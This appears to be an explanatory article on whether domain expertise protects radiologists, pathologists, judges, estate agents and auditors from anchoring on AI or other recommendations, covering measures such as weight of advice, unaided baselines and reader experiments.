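# Does domain expertise protect decision-makers from anchoring on AI recommendations?

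## What anchoring on an AI recommendation is and how it is measured

People who see an AI system's recommendation before they decide tend to move their judgment toward it, even when the recommendation is wrong. Organizations that use such systems often leave the final decision to a qualified person, expecting that person to catch the system's mistakes. Whether domain expertise gives that protection depends a good deal on what one measures.

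The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on the BI-RADS scale, which radiologists use to grade how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a newly developed AI product had chosen the categories. The first 10 of 50 suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent.

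Experience evidently made some difference. The senior readers may have been less influenced by the AI's suggestion, better at spotting a bad one, or simply better at reading mammograms, with or without AI. Distinguishing these explanations requires a few definitions and some simple arithmetic.

### Anchoring, automation bias and algorithm aversion

Anchoring is the tendency of a person's judgment to shift toward a figure or answer they have already seen. Tversky and Kahneman described it in 1974, showing that even an irrelevant number shifts people's estimates toward it. It can happen without a machine and even when people are careful. A radiologist may study an image carefully and still choose a category closer to the suggested one than she would have without the suggestion.

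Automation bias means accepting an automated system's output, or its silence, without enough checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues in which automated cues serve as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong recommendation, as in the mammography case. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a doctor signs a dangerous prescription because no alert appeared.

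*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) treats anchoring on machine output as a facet of automation bias, and the two overlap in errors of commission. But experimenters can measure anchoring as a shift in someone's judgment, while they mostly infer the lack of checking in automation bias from the errors people make.

Algorithm aversion, by contrast, means giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine rather than a human, so identifying it requires a comparison with a human adviser. An auditor who moves 30 percent of the way toward a figure from software, but 50 percent of the way toward the same figure from a colleague, is both anchored and averse. Rejecting AI advice is not enough to show aversion. *Under what influence*, by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, lists algorithmic aversion as the bias behind cases where a person's first answer was right, the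 AI's was wrong, and the person kept the first answer. That person may simply have recognized that the AI was wrong.

### Weight of advice

For numerical judgments the usual measure is the weight of advice, which goes back to Harvey and Fischer (1997). The person makes a first estimate, sees the advice, and gives a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Someone who first estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50 has moved 10 of the 20 points, a weight of 0.5. No movement gives 0 and full adoption gives 1. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people move on average only about 30 percent of the way toward advice, though general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI system in a 2022 study averaged about 0.54. (Whether a weight of 0.5 is a bias at all depends on how good the advice is.)

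The ratio is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice and erratic when the two are close. For example, a person who goes from 59 to 62 after advice of 60 gets a weight of 3. A person who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight. Researchers therefore often drop cases where the gap is small and clip the remaining weights to the range from 0 to 1, which can hide strong reactions toward or away from the advice.

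These choices affect results. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people revised their forecasts after advice from an AI system or a human expert. With small gaps dropped and ratios clipped, the weight on advice was 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert. A regression, which estimates how much the first forecast and the advice each contribute to the final one, gave 0.55 for both. Only the first method shows a faint sign of algorithm aversion.

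Other fixes have problems too. Rosbach and colleagues use a normalized version that divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. The score always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show the direction of the move. A person who starts at 40, sees advice of 60 and moves to 20 has a weight of advice of −1 but a normalized score of 0.33, which looks like moderate adoption. Regression handles out-of-range values better, but the contributions of person and machine are hard to separate when both work from the same evidence and so give similar estimates.

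No version of the measure accounts for whether the advice was right. A mean of 0.5 can come from a group in which everyone moves halfway toward the advice, or from one in which half the people adopt it fully and the rest ignore it.

### Yes/no decisions

Many decisions, such as whether a scan shows a fracture, have no intermediate answer, so the weight of advice records only whether the person switched. What matters is whether the advice they followed or rejected was right. The four possible outcomes are following right advice, rejecting wrong advice, following wrong advice (over-reliance) and rejecting right advice (under-reliance).

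*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small pilot mostly with nurses, supplies counts for all four:

| | Recommendation right (680) | Recommendation wrong (748) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician follows | 568 | 374 |
| Clinician rejects | 112 | 374 |

The rejections include 50 unrecorded decisions, so the counts in the lower row are somewhat too high. The clinicians followed about 84 percent of the correct recommendations and 50 percent of the wrong ones. The difference, about 34 percentage points, is a simple measure of discrimination, which is how much more often people follow correct advice than wrong advice.

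We can't say that a clinician followed an AI recommendation without knowing what the clinician would have decided alone. If a doctor and an AI system are each right on 80 of 100 yes/no cases and their errors are independent, they will agree on about 68 cases even if the doctor never sees the AI's answers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that we can't infer reliance when a person's first decision already matches the advice.

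The remedy is to record a person's first answer before the advice appears. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used this two-step design. The drawback is that in practice the recommendation is often on the screen from the start, as it was for the mammogram readers, and people who have already committed to an answer may be less influenced by it.

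Recording a person's judgment before they see the advice lets researchers count negative consultations, in which the person changes a correct first judgment to a wrong one after wrong advice. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) proposed this count as a measure of automation bias in *Automation bias*, their review of clinical decision support. The rate depends on the denominator. Suppose the advice is wrong on 20 of 100 cases, a doctor was right at first on 16 of those 20, and she changes 4 of the 16 to wrong answers. Her rate is 4 percent of all decisions, but 25 percent of the decisions in which a negative consultation could occur. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all decisions in their experiment with pathologists and found a rate of about 7 percent.

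### Two meanings of "protected"

The claim that expertise protects people from anchoring can mean that experts move less toward all advice, good and bad, or that they are better at telling good advice from bad. A person can have the first protection without the second.

Suppose three people each face 100 yes/no cases in which the AI's answer contradicts their own first answer. The AI is right in 60 cases and the person is right in the other 40.

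| | Switches when the AI is right (of 60) | Switches when the AI is wrong (of 40) | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 45 (75%) | 30 (75%) | 55 |
| Stubborn specialist | 15 (25%) | 10 (25%) | 45 |
| Discerning specialist | 45 (75%) | 10 (25%) | 75 |

The two specialists would get the same score in an experiment that measured only responses to wrong advice, since each follows it 10 times against the layperson's 30. Yet the stubborn specialist is no better than the layperson at telling good advice from bad, and gets the fewest correct answers of the three. But if the AI were right in only 40 of these cases and the person in 60, the same switching rates would give the stubborn specialist 55 correct answers and the layperson 45. Switching less often helps when one's own judgment is better than the AI's, whereas telling good advice from bad helps in both situations.

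*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the separation. It defines a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. It then compares the person with two ideal decision-makers. The first uses the available information perfectly. The second does too, but must follow the AI exactly as often as the person did. The gap between the two ideals is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the gap between the second ideal and the person is the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

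The stubborn specialist followed the AI 25 times. If the evidence were good enough to settle every case, an ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the AI exactly 25 times would have done so only when it was right, and finished with 65 correct answers. An ideal decision-maker without that limit would have finished with 100. The specialist therefore lost 35 correct answers by following the AI too seldom and 20 by following it in the wrong cases. Real evidence rarely settles every case, so the framework judges decision-makers only against the best possible use of the evidence they had.

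How often people follow an AI's recommendations does not by itself determine how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in two out of three yes/no cases. People who follow it in two out of three cases can get anywhere from 33.3 to 100 percent of all cases right, depending on which recommendations they follow.

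Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found such a shift in real people, though they were laypeople. Their 240 participants judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. One group saw only its overall verdict, while another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, each with an explanation. Showing the separate verdicts raised the rate at which participants followed right advice from 67.8 to 77.4 percent, and wrong advice from 56.2 to 64.6 percent. Accuracy rose from 61.8 to 66.9 percent, almost entirely because participants agreed more often with a system that was usually right. They were hardly better at telling right advice from wrong, since the gap between the two rates of following barely changed.

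### The unaided baseline

The errors people make after receiving wrong AI advice show its influence only when compared with the errors people make on the same cases without advice. Cases that an AI system gets wrong are often hard for people too, so people may make the same mistakes on their own.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* shows how large this share can be. When physicians saw a wrong diagnostic suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations, or 57 percent. In the control group, the software ran in the background without showing physicians its output, yet their diagnoses matched its wrong suggestion in 19 of 47 consultations, or 40 percent. Without the control group, one would have attributed the full 57 percent to the AI. The difference of about 16 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.09),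 so the study cannot rule out that the display had no effect.

This matters especially when comparing experts with novices, because experts make fewer errors unaided. Suppose wrong advice raises a specialist's error rate on a set of cases from 15 to 35 percent, and a layperson's from 40 to 60 percent. The advice added 20 points to both rates, although comparing only the rates under wrong advice, 35 and 60 percent, would suggest that expertise protects strongly. Whether the two were equally affected still depends on the scale, because the specialist lost 20 of 85 correct answers (24 percent) and the layperson lost 20 of 60 (33 percent).

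The mammography figures have this weakness because the 82.3 percent for very experienced readers is their accuracy when the AI's suggestion was correct, not their accuracy without AI. The drop to 45.5 percent with incorrect suggestions therefore combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from incorrect ones.

Experimenters can obtain a baseline from a group that works without AI, or from each person's own first answers. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had medical students prescribe with correct support, with incorrect support and with none. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, compared people's readings before and after they saw the AI's output. Among students, accuracy rose by 13.0 points when the AI was right and fell by 9.6 when it was wrong, compared with a rise of 13.4 and a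 fall of 4.8 for all participants together. A general reluctance to take advice among the other participants would not explain the smaller overall loss, because it would also have reduced the gain from right advice.

### What counts as expertise

"Expert" can refer to at least four things. Task skill is the ability to make the decision correctly. Seniority is time spent in a profession, and credentials are the formal license to practice it. AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work and fail. A person can have one of these without the others. For example, a software engineer may know how image classifiers go wrong but be unable to read a chest X-ray.

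The Medical Republic's *Do AI doctors dream of electric patients?* (2021) describes an X-ray experiment in which physicians who weren't radiologists had less practice at reading X-rays than the radiologists and trusted the AI advice more. Grouping participants by medical degree would have hidden this difference. Years of experience are also an imperfect measure of skill at a specific task. Rosbach and colleagues asked their pathologists for their years in the field, in four broad bands, but someone can spend 15 years in pathology without becoming especially good at one particular estimate.

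Mishra and colleagues measured knowledge of cars and familiarity with AI separately, but they excluded professional dealers and appraisers. Leaving out professionals is common. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers. The most direct measure of task skill is a person's unaided accuracy on the same kind of case, which every two-step experiment already collects. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers mostly ask people to rate their own expertise instead.

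## Why expertise should protect, and why it might not

We can't tell whether someone moved too far toward an AI's answer without knowing how far they should have moved. Under the standard statistical rule for numerical estimates, experts should move less than novices.

### The best weight on advice

Suppose a person and an AI system estimate the same quantity. Neither tends to err in a particular direction, and their errors are independent. The final answer should then be an average of the two estimates, with more weight on the more accurate one. The weight that minimizes the expected squared error is

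best weight on the AI = (1 / AI's variance) / (1 / AI's variance + 1 / person's variance)

The variance is the square of the typical error, and the precision is the inverse of the variance. The best weight on the AI is its share of the total precision.

Suppose an expert's typical error is 10 units, a novice's is 20, and an AI's is 10 at first and 5 after improvements.

| | Expert (error 10) | Novice (error 20) |
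|---|---|---|
| AI error 10: best weight on the AI | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Movement toward advice 30 units away | 15 | 24 |
| Typical error of the final answer | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| AI error 5: best weight on the AI | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Movement toward advice 30 units away | 24 | 28 |
| Typical error of the final answer | 4.5 | 4.9 |

If both people's first estimates happen to be right and the weaker AI's figure is 30 units too high, the expert moves 15 units in the wrong direction and the novice moves 24. The expert is better protected only because she needs advice less. Neither has reasoned badly, since the weights they use give them the most accurate answers over many cases.

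That protection shrinks as the AI improves. With the better AI, the expert moves 24 units, as far as the novice moved with the weaker one, and the gap between expert and novice falls from 9 units to about 4. An expert who follows AI more closely than she did a few years ago may be responding correctly to a better system. The rule also suggests that people often take too little advice, because the average movement of about 30 percent mentioned earlier is right only for someone whose typical error is about two-thirds of the adviser's.

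Independence is a strong assumption, because many AI systems learn from labels that experts supplied and may repeat the experts' mistakes. If the AI's typical error is half the expert's and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the AI is 1, so the expert's own estimate adds nothing even though she is competent.

The rule also treats all advice from a given system alike, but real systems sometimes fail badly on a single case. An expert has another advantage here, because she is more likely to notice such a failure. With the weaker AI, her estimate typically differs from the AI's by about 14 units, so a gap of 30 suggests that something has gone wrong. The novice's estimate typically differs by about 22 units, so the same gap looks fairly ordinary to him. The expert may keep this advantage as the AI improves, because large gaps become rarer and stand out more, but she then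 also has more reason to suspect her own estimate.

### When following advice is a bias

People can follow wrong advice for good reasons if someone has misled them about its quality. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) raises this objection to a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues. Online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using data about each student and a statistical model's prediction. The experimenters told the workers that the model was 85 percent accurate and chose 15 training examples that supported this claim. The model was right on only 58 percent of the 36 test cases, partly because the experimenters had reversed eight of its predictions.

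Rastogi and colleagues took agreement with the reversed predictions as a sign of anchoring. They found less of it among workers who had 25 seconds per case than among those with less time, though Collins thinks the result barely reaches statistical significance. He also points out that the experiment recorded only whether workers disagreed with the model. In these data, a worker who starts from the model's answer and adjusts too little looks the same as one who accepts it unless something is clearly wrong.

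Deferring was reasonable because everything the experimenters had told and shown the workers indicated that the model was 85 percent accurate. Suppose a worker alone is right 60 percent of the time, with errors independent of the model's. If the model is 85 percent accurate, it will be right in about 79 percent of the cases where the two disagree, so the worker should defer to the model. If it is 58 percent accurate, it will be right in about 48 percent of those cases, and the worker should very slightly prefer her own answer.

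In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues trained the model without three useful variables that the workers could see, such as hours of study. On the cases the model got wrong, workers without its help were more accurate than every assisted group, and the researchers attributed this to anchoring. Collins replies that the assisted groups did much better on the cases the model got right. Whatever made people follow fewer wrong predictions also made them follow fewer right ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

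Collins believes that people more often give AI advice too little weight than too much. He reanalyzed a 2018 forecasting experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey and found that people who chose to use a model and could change ten of its forecasts made them less accurate. He also cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of humans and AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. These results are most relevant where the AI is more accurate than the person.

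His objection does succeed against any study that only counts how often people follow wrong advice. But people are biased if they move toward a number that carries no information, or if they give advice more weight than the adviser's known record supports, for example by treating a system they know to be 60 percent accurate as if it were right 85 percent of the time. They are also biased if the advice changes how they read the evidence, because they then count the advice twice. A radiologist who sees an AI's suggestion of cancer may find a shadow more suspicious than she otherwise would, and then treat the suggestion as independent confirmation of what she saw.

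### Experience, trust and self-confidence

The theory of technology dominance, which Arnold and Sutton developed in accounting research and proposed in 1998, predicts that inexperienced people will over-rely on software that recommends professional judgments. Someone with little experience of a task has few independent grounds for questioning the software and tends to let it decide. According to the theory, an experienced person relies on the software only if she knows it and it approaches the problem roughly as she would, so experts risk rejecting good advice from a system whose reasoning looks unfamiliar. The theory also includes the longer-term worry that people who learn a job with such software may never acquire the skill to check it.

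A different explanation, from research on automation, is that people compare their trust in the machine with their confidence in themselves. Lee and Moray (1994) had operators run a simulated pasteurization plant and found that they tended to use automatic control when they trusted it more than their own ability to control the plant by hand. Skill would then protect people only by making them more confident, and an expert who doubted their own ability would defer to the machine more readily than a confident novice.

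Overconfidence can look like protection. Suppose the expert in the table, whose typical error is 10, believes it is 5. With the weaker AI, she will give the advice a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5. If the AI's figure is 30 units from hers, she will move 6 units toward it instead of 15. She would look impressive in an experiment with planted errors, but the typical error of her final answers would rise from 7.1 to 8.2. With the better AI, it would rise from 4.5 to 5.6, a proportionally larger increase.

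But confident experts do not always resist an outside number. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reviews experiments in which German legal professionals sentenced hypothetical defendants after hearing a prosecutor's demand. Those with experience in criminal law felt much more certain of their sentences than those without it, but the demand influenced both groups to a similar degree. People's certainty was unrelated to how much the demand influenced them. Self-confidence may determine how much weight people deliberately give to advice but do little to reduce an influence they don't notice.

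Mussweiler and Strack's selective accessibility model explains how such an influence could work. A judge who considers whether five years is too long or too short first tests the idea that five years is right. She recalls facts that would fit it, such as the defendant's use of force, and those facts then come to mind more easily when she chooses the sentence. Englich suggests that experts may find more facts to fit the number than novices do, because they have seen more similar cases. In one experiment, legal experts sorted words as incriminating or exculpatory and recognized the incriminating ones much faster after a high sentencing demand than after a low one. This is some direct support for the model's effect on experts' memory, but it doesn't show that experts recall more such facts than novices.

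### Tests with judges, estate agents and auditors

The cleanest test for bias uses a number that everyone knows is meaningless. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) ran such a test in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*. Judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read the file of a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. The prosecutor in the case demanded either three or nine months on probation, and participants were told that the number was random. They first said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then gave their own sentence. The average sentences were about four months after the low demand and six after the high one, according to The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges*.

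In a further experiment, junior lawyers with some courtroom experience rolled dice to determine the demand. The experimenters had loaded the dice to give three or nine. The average sentence was about five months after a three and eight months after a nine. Afterwards, 79 percent of the participants said that the demand had been irrelevant to their decision. Later accounts often describe these lawyers as judges. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) is one example.

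The same research group also tested less absurd sources, using a rape case. *Anchoring effect* (Mussweiler, Englich and Strack) describes an experiment in which judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience received a demand of either 12 or 34 months from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. *Confronting Cognitive “Anchoring Effect” and “Blind Spot” Biases In Federal Sentencing* (Bennett, 2014) recounts another, in which a journalist telephoned to ask whether the sentence would be above or below a given length, either one year or three. We can compare the four experiments by dividing the gap between the average sentences by the gap between the numbers participants were given.

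| Source of the number | Participants | Gap between numbers | Gap between sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand described as random | 39 judges and prosecutors | 6 months | about 2 months | about 33% |
| Dice | 52 junior lawyers | 6 months | about 3 months | about 50% |
| Computer science student | 16 judges | 22 months | 7.8 months | 35% |
| Journalist's question | 42 judges and prosecutors | 24 months | 8.0 months | 33% |

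Legal training clearly does not make people immune to anchoring. The evidence that experience makes no difference is weaker. Dividing 39 people by high or low demand and then by experience leaves only about ten in each group, so a moderate benefit of experience could easily go undetected. Everyone compared also had legal training, so the comparisons can't show how laypeople would have responded.

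The experimental procedure may also have strengthened the effect. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, point out that real judges don't have to declare a demand too high or too low before sentencing, and that anchoring can disappear when experimenters leave out this step. They add that following a real prosecutor's demand may be a rational use of information. Rachlinski and colleagues concede something similar about their own earlier experiments. In one, US judges awarded an injured plaintiff an average of $1,249,000, but only $882,000 if they had first rejected a motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000. The motion was frivolous, but a judge could have read it as a sign that the defendant thought the injuries were minor.

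Northcraft and Neale (1987) gave estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, a realistic task and plenty of information. The agents toured houses and received the usual ten-page packet, which was identical for every agent except for the listing price. In the results Bennett reproduces, agents who saw a listing price of $119,900 appraised the house at $114,204 on average, and those who saw $149,900 appraised it at $128,754. The average appraisals differed by $14,550, which is 49 percent of the $30,000 difference in listing prices. Only one agent in ten named the listing price among the top three considerations.

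Most of that difference came from the lowest listing price. Agents who saw a listing price of $129,900 appraised the house at $126,772, and raising the listing price by another $20,000 added only about $2,000 to the appraisal. With a few dozen agents across four prices, this pattern may be chance, but it is consistent with agents having a firm idea of the most a house could be worth.

Northcraft and Neale also gave the task to students. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Daniel Kahneman puts the anchoring effect at 41 percent for the agents and 48 percent for business students with no real estate experience. He adds that the students admitted the listing price had influenced them, whereas the agents denied it. Professional experience seems to have reduced the influence slightly at best, and to have made the agents less aware of it.

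Joyce and Biddle (1981) asked practicing auditors how many of every 1,000 companies audited by large accounting firms had significant fraud by top management. Half of the auditors first said whether the number was above 10, and the others whether it was above 200. The first group's average estimate was about 16.5 per 1,000, and the second group's was about 43.1. The difference between these estimates was only 14 percent of the difference between 10 and 200. The auditors asked about 200 evidently thought it far too high, but their average estimate was still more than double the other group's.

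### When knowledge helps

Other research finds that knowledge reduces anchoring. Smith, Windschitl and Bruchmann (2013), in *Knowledge Matters*, found weaker anchoring among people who knew more about the subject of the question. Rachlinski and colleagues cite this study for the conclusion that experience reduces anchoring without eliminating it. Bennett describes a meta-analysis by Orr and Guthrie in which opening offers influenced experienced negotiators less, but still substantially.

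Henrizi, Himmelsbach and Hunziker (2021), in *Anchoring and adjustment effects on audit judgments*, found anchoring among 85 Swiss auditors, but less among those who knew about biases and heuristics. That knowledge is different from auditing skill, and the auditors who had it may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

These findings may be compatible if anchoring depends on how narrow a range of answers a person considers plausible. In an experiment by Mussweiler and Strack that Bennett reports, people estimated the average temperature in the Antarctic after seeing one of four numbers. Their average estimate was about −41°C after seeing −43°C and about −25°C after seeing −17°C. The absurd numbers 700°C and 900°C led to average estimates of about −23°C and −24°C, close to the estimate that followed −17°C. Once a number was far outside the range people thought possible, making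 it more extreme had almost no further effect.

This fits an older explanation of anchoring in which people start from an unacceptable number and stop adjusting at the first answer they find acceptable. A valuer might think a painting is worth between $190,000 and $210,000, and a layperson between $150,000 and $250,000. After a suggestion of $300,000, the valuer would adjust down to $210,000 and the layperson to $250,000. A suggestion of $205,000 falls within both ranges, so neither has a clear reason to reject it.

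Professional experience does not always narrow the range of judgments. When Englich and her colleagues gave experienced judges the shoplifting file, the judges' decisions ranged from acquittal to 15 months in prison. Judges cannot check their past sentences against a correct value, because none exists. Auditors rarely learn how much fraud went undetected. Estate agents see sale prices, but listing prices may have influenced those too. By contrast, people who answer factual questions can know the answer or something close to it.

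Experts may also understand a case well but have no stable way to turn that understanding into a number. Frederick and Mochon, whose work Rachlinski and colleagues describe, found that people gave a lower estimate of a giraffe's weight in pounds if they had just estimated a raccoon's. But the raccoon estimate did not affect how many grand pianos they thought would balance a giraffe. It had evidently changed how they used the pound scale without changing how heavy they thought a giraffe was.

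Something similar may happen with prison sentences. Rachlinski and colleagues gave judges a manslaughter case and asked some to set the sentence in years and others in months. According to The Law Project, the average sentence was 9.7 years among judges who answered in years and 5.5 years among those who answered in months.

Two experiments by Rachlinski and his colleagues suggest how much a clear standard can reduce anchoring. In one, specialist bankruptcy judges set a new interest rate under a Supreme Court rule that starts from the prime rate and adds an amount for risk. Seeing the original rate of 21 percent, which they were told was irrelevant, raised their average from 6.52 to 7.98 percent. In the other, judges awarded damages for mental anguish, for which no such rule exists. When the plaintiff mentioned that someone on a television court show had received $415,300, the median award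 rose from $6,250 to $50,000. The cases differ too much for a strict comparison, but the proportional change was much smaller among the bankruptcy judges, whose rule left them less discretion.

Having other figures in mind may help for a similar reason. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* quotes a synthesis of experiments on legal decisions, which found that anchoring seems weaker when the decision-maker has several salient numbers to consider. An experienced person can often recall such numbers from memory.

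If this explanation is right, specialists should be good at resisting absurd AI output, such as a dose ten times too high. They should have a much smaller advantage when the AI makes a mistake that another competent specialist might have made. The amount of protection measured in an experiment would then depend partly on how implausible the planted errors are.

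## Reader experiments in radiology and other image diagnosis

Many of the experiments with wrong AI advice have tested specialists who read medical images. The AI's errors are often plausible, such as a harmless loop in a blood vessel marked as a dangerous bulge, so an expert can't dismiss them at a glance.

### The Cologne mammography experiment

The 2023 mammography experiment described earlier came from University Hospital Cologne. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues divided the 27 radiologists into three groups by experience. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), gives the group sizes.

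| Experience | Readers | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers did almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were right. Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, an inexperienced reader typically rated about two correctly, a moderately experienced reader three, and a very experienced reader five or six. Most of the advantage of experience therefore appeared in the top group, whose members averaged more than 15 years' experience.

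That group had only five members. The published averages and spreads imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about 34 to 57 percent for its accuracy when the suggestions were wrong, compared with about 10 to 29 percent for the inexperienced readers. The difference is probably more than chance variation between readers. But all the readers saw the same dozen wrong suggestions, and a different set might have produced a larger or smaller gap.

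The researchers also calculated a "degree of bias" for suggestions that put the category too high. It averaged 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers, so even moderate experience seems to have helped on this measure.

The experiment had no unaided baseline, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. The experimenters, rather than a real AI system, chose which cases had errors, so the 12 cases need not have been unusually hard, but we still don't know how each group would have done on them without AI.

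The AI was also simulated, and its first ten suggestions were all correct. After seeing them, a reader with no prior opinion of the AI could reasonably expect the next suggestion to have about a 92 percent chance of being right (11/12, by Laplace's rule of succession). In the remaining 40 cases, only 70 percent were right. Some of the deference was therefore a sensible response to a misleading record, as in the student-performance experiment that Collins criticized. Experienced readers may have had a further advantage, because a reader who recognizes the first few errors has reason to trust later suggestions less.

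### The same readers with and without AI

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) included the baseline that the Cologne experiment lacked. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst, on 20 scans. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI system and once without it. Ten of the scans contained a false alarm that the system had actually produced.

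Each group had three readers, so it made 30 judgments about the ten false alarms in each condition.

| Experience | Rated "certainly no aneurysm": alone | With AI | Recommended a follow-up scan: alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 | 7 | 10 | 22 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Very experienced | 19 | 19 | 11 | 9 |

Without AI, the three groups judged these spots about equally well, so the large difference with AI can't be due to senior readers being better at recognizing harmless vessels. The false alarms seem to have influenced the groups to different degrees.

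The inexperienced readers also gained the most from the system. Their sensitivity, the share of real aneurysms they found, rose from 69 to 100 percent. Their specificity, the share of patients without aneurysms whom they correctly cleared, fell from 81 to 66 percent, though this drop could be due to chance. They evidently followed the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong.

The very experienced readers had little to gain from the system, because they missed only about two of 36 aneurysms when working alone. They resisted false alarms in the experiment, but it can't show whether they would have accepted help on cases they found difficult. Their average reading time fell from 154 to 118 seconds when they used the system, so they didn't simply ignore it.

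Most increases in a reader's suspicion of an aneurysm were in arteries that the same reader had confidently rated normal without AI. A confident first reading therefore did not reliably prevent influence, at least among less experienced readers. But a reader may change a recommendation without changing their belief. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it.

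Each group had only three readers, and the researchers tested each group's change separately instead of testing whether the groups differed. Experience labels also vary between experiments. The "very experienced" readers here were certified neuroradiologists, but one had only four years in neuroradiology.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 breast imaging simulation, found a similar pattern among residents. The researchers deliberately supplied wrong estimates of cancer risk in half of 300 assessments. Residents gave correct BI-RADS ratings in 72.7 percent of assessments with right estimates and 62.0 percent with wrong ones, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Early-stage residents were significantly less accurate with the wrong estimates, while advanced residents' accuracy stayed about the same.

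*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* suggests that qualified radiographers may be better than students at telling right AI advice from wrong. In the experiment, 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers looked for abnormalities on X-rays of the arm and hand. The AI had done well on laboratory images but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations used. Wrong advice reduced accuracy twice as much among the students as among all participants together, while right advice helped the students and the full group about equally.

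If every participant counted equally in the overall figures, the qualified radiographers would have gained about 14 points from right advice and lost nothing from wrong advice. But each participant saw only three examinations, typically with one or two AI errors, so the estimate for the radiographers could easily be off by several points.

### Pathologists and time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 participants, nearly all of them experienced. Twenty-five were pathologists, and 15 had worked in the field for more than 15 years. The participants estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a real AI system. The system was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

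The AI improved estimates on average. Their typical distance from the true percentage of tumor cells fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But a pathologist also needs to know whether a sample has at least 25 percent tumor cells, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of 560 assessments, participants moved their estimate across that threshold to the AI's side. This corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in the other 38. Those 38 are the negative consultations counted in the 7 percent rate given earlier.

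Some of those 38 changes might have happened without the AI. People who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, sometimes give different answers, and a small difference is enough to cross a threshold. No group repeated the task without AI, so the experiment can't separate the AI's influence from ordinary inconsistency.

More experienced participants relied less on the AI. The researchers estimated that the normalized reliance score fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience. A participant with more than 15 years' experience would score about 0.18 lower than one with fewer than five. But only two people had fewer than five years' experience, so the estimate depends mainly on comparisons among those with five or more. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a 2005 study by Dreiseitl and Binder in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change a diagnosis after a computer system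 contradicted it.

The estimate combines right and wrong advice, so it shows that experienced pathologists moved less toward the AI's advice, but not that they were better at choosing when to move. Participants as a whole had some ability to tell good advice from bad, since they moved less toward the AI's poorer estimates, though they still moved toward them.

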